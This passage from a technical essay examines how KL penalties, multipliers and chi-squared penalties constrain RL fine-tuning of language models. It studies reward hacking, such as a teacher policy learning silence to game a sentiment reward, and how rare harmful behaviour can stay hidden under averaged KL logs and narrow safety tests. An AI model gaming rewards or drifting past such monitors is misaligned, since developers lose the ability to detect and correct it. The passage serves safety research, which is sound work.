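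This failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as with checkers that return 0 or 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also helps, because no advantage in a group of 16 can then exceed √15 ≈ 3.9, however high the top score is. Dr. GRPO omits this division and so keeps the full size of the outlier. Although the division weakens the KL penalty on nearly solved prompts, it also protects against extreme reward errors, which is a reason to be careful about removing it when the reward is a learned model.

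### A reference that leaves room for harm

A KL limit keeps the policy near the reference, so its value as a safety constraint depends on which actions the reference gives some probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference trained to predict a trusted demonstrator, such as a careful human. This training makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, but KL(π_θ‖trusted) can still be large, even if π_θ equals the reference. For example, if the reference gives a probability of 0.1% to an action the demonstrator never takes, KL(π_θ‖trusted) is infinite for a policy identical to the reference.

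Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor that favors simple explanations. In a situation unlike any in its data, the predictor still assigns some probability to the demonstrator switching to a simple new pattern. If a program 20 bits longer describes that switch, the switch gets a relative weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and a policy can adopt the pattern with a KL divergence of about 13.9 nats. This divergence doesn't depend on how well the demonstrator has behaved, and more data increases it only extremely slowly, by making simple unprecedented situations rarer.

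The theorem is about a predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. A policy played a teacher in a text conversation, and its reward was the sentiment of the student's replies. The base model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, a constant KL penalty was "swamped and ignored", and penalties large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. The researchers therefore designed the network so that the total KL of a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

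The policies stayed within their KL limits but still behaved badly. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation contained a few silences, the reference policy also assigned a higher probability to further silences. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time. A language model judged the reference policy's conversations better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat one.

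In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was as common as before at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. A model's behavior can therefore change completely while the logged per-token KL stays low.

The harm in this experiment was mild, and the reference had no safety training. A reference trained to refuse would presumably impose a larger KL penalty on harmful behavior, though it would rarely assign that behavior a probability of exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator assigns, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy within a given KL divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this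 reference for a language model.

### Averages and resets

The logged KL is an average over prompts. If, on one prompt in 10,000, the trained model always shows a behavior that the reference model shows with a probability of one in a million, the average rises by about 0.0014 nats, which is too little to notice in a training curve. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* makes a similar point about TRPO, an older method that limits the mean KL of each update although its theory requires a limit on the maximum.

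Averaging over steps can hide the cumulative effect of small deviations when an agent acts many times in a row. In a simulated diabetes care example from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Each action was close to the reference's, but patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

Resetting the reference removes the cap over the whole run. Copying the optimal policy into the reference and training to the optimum again is equivalent to halving β. Under the plain objective at β = 0.1, one reset raises the probability of the one-in-a-million behavior from 2.2% to 99.8%.

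### Why an actual run may stay safe anyway

Most of these arguments show that a bad policy exists within the KL limit, or that unlimited training would find one. Ordinary training searches less thoroughly. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million samples, so a one-in-a-million behavior would appear about twice. The algorithm can't directly reinforce a behavior it never samples, although learning on other prompts could make that behavior more common. A one-in-a-thousand behavior would appear about 2,000 times, giving the algorithm many chances to reinforce it.

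The worked example also assumed that only the harmful behavior earns reward. If proper answers earn the same reward as cheating, the two keep their relative odds. So if the reference model answers properly 20% of the time and cheats once in a million attempts, cheating can rise to at most five in a million. This holds for the plain, forward-KL and normalized versions. The danger comes from harmful behavior that scores better than the acceptable alternatives, or from tasks with no acceptable solution.

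A low realized KL gives a real guarantee, whatever β produced it. Sorting responses into two classes, those that show a behavior and those that don't, can't increase the KL. If the behavior's probability goes from q to p, then

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) ≥ p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)).

For a one-in-a-million behavior, this gives:

| Realized KL per response (nats) | Highest possible probability of the behavior |
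|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

Long reasoning runs are unlikely to qualify, because their KL adds up over thousands of tokens. Most of that drift is probably in style and reasoning rather than in one rare behavior, but the KL alone isn't enough to confirm this. The figures also apply only to prompts like those the developer used to measure the KL.

There is good evidence that well-tuned KL penalties prevent ordinary reward hacking. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The starting policy scored 16.4 on this reward, and training changed the score to 9.2 without a penalty and 16.8 with the best KL coefficient. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found the penalty important with an ordinary reward model, but unnecessary after training the reward model to avoid overestimates.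 This fits the description of the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), since the penalty limits the damage a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward.

### Alternatives, and whether they survive a change of normalization

A developer who wants an actual limit has several options, which differ in what they limit and in whether the configured value means the same thing after a change in advantage normalization.

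| Safeguard | What it limits | After a change of normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | Nothing directly | Strength changes |
| Target-KL controller | Average KL | Target keeps its meaning, and β readjusts |
| Lagrange multiplier on the KL | Average KL | Limit keeps its meaning |
| Lagrange multiplier on a harm score | Average harm score | Limit keeps its meaning |
| Per-prompt KL limit | KL on each training prompt | Limit keeps its meaning |
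| χ² penalty with a fixed coefficient | How many times likelier a response can become | Strength changes, but far less |
| Tests on safety prompts | Measured rate of harm | Unaffected |

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used is the simplest fix. If removing the division by σ makes the penalty too strong, the measured KL falls and the controller lowers β. But it is slow to respond, because it changes β by at most 2% per update. Raising β tenfold takes at least 117 updates, and the policy can drift in the meantime. The controller also fails if β has no effect, as with k1 in the loss, or if a clamp distorts the measured KL.

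A Lagrange multiplier works in much the same way, except that it can fall to zero while the KL is under the limit. A typical update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(KL − δ)),

where η is a step size. The controller pushes the KL toward its target from both sides, while the multiplier only acts against an excess.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the multiplier directly to harm. A second model, trained on people's judgments of harmfulness, scores each response for harm. Training maximizes reward subject to a limit on the average harm score, and the multiplier λ rises while that average is too high. Limiting harm seems better than limiting KL, because it lets the model change freely in harmless ways. The method also keeps a KL penalty, whose strength relative to the reward increases with λ. The code subtracts half of the penalty from the reward and adds half to the harm score. It then subtracts λ times the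 harm score from the reward and divides the result by 1 + λ. The KL term keeps a weight of β/2 while the reward's weight falls to 1/(1 + λ), so the KL coefficient relative to the reward is β(1 + λ)/2. Before any normalization of advantages, this is β/2 at λ = 0 and 5β at λ = 9.

The cost model can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model, and an average cost can hide rare disasters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also argues that multiplier methods guarantee the limit only on average, and it replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies whenever the expected cost exceeds the threshold. *HC-RLHF*, as described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), instead requires the constraint to hold with high probability.

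*QUATRO* (2026) gives every prompt its own KL limit and multiplier, so a low KL on some training prompts can't offset a high KL on others. But it limits the distance from the old policy, so drift can still compound from batch to batch, as it does with clipping. Limiting the distance from a frozen reference instead would be closer to a safety constraint. A limit of 1 nat per response would then keep the probability of the one-in-a-million behavior at or below 9.5% on every training prompt, at any reward scale, if the code could estimate each prompt's KL accurately from a few responses.

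Another approach is to change the divergence. The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio z = π_θ/π_ref, while KL averages log z, so χ² penalizes large increases much more. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a χ² penalty to DPO by replacing log z with z + log z. With rewards between 0 and R, no response can become more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and about 22,000.

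With this penalty, the optimal probability of the one-in-a-million behavior is about nine in a million at β = 0.1 and 0.1% at β = 0.001. If a GRPO-style run with very large groups divided the reward by σ but left the penalty unchanged, the probability at β = 0.1 would rise to about 460 in a million. The behavior would still be rare, whereas with an exact KL penalty the same change would raise its probability from 2% to certainty. The drawback of the first penalty is that it suppresses rare good answers just as strongly.

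Laidlaw and colleagues connect the χ² divergence to the true reward. Suppose that the proxy reward has a correlation c with the true reward on the reference's own behavior. Measuring gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²)) / c.

With c = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. At χ² = 4 the bound is −0.25, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. The standard deviations here come from the reference policy and stay fixed, unlike GRPO's σ. In the language-model experiment, the best χ² run scored 16.9, compared with 16.8 for KL, and this gap is smaller than the spread between the KL seeds. Other divergences can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that gain probability are those that are optimal for the flawed reward, even if the reference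 policy is perfectly trustworthy.

A developer can test for harm directly by sampling answers to safety prompts at every checkpoint, and stop or roll back when the rate of harm exceeds a threshold. Such tests don't depend on β, the estimator or the normalization. Rarer harm takes more samples to detect. Zero harmful answers in 1,000 samples puts the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million samples with no harmful answers. The growth in the worked example is much easier to catch. At a rate of 2.2%, a test of 300 samples would miss the behavior about once in 800 tries. The prompts also have to resemble the ones that elicit harmful answers. The search-trained models that kept refusing direct requests but did worse on adversarial ones would have passed a test made only of direct requests.
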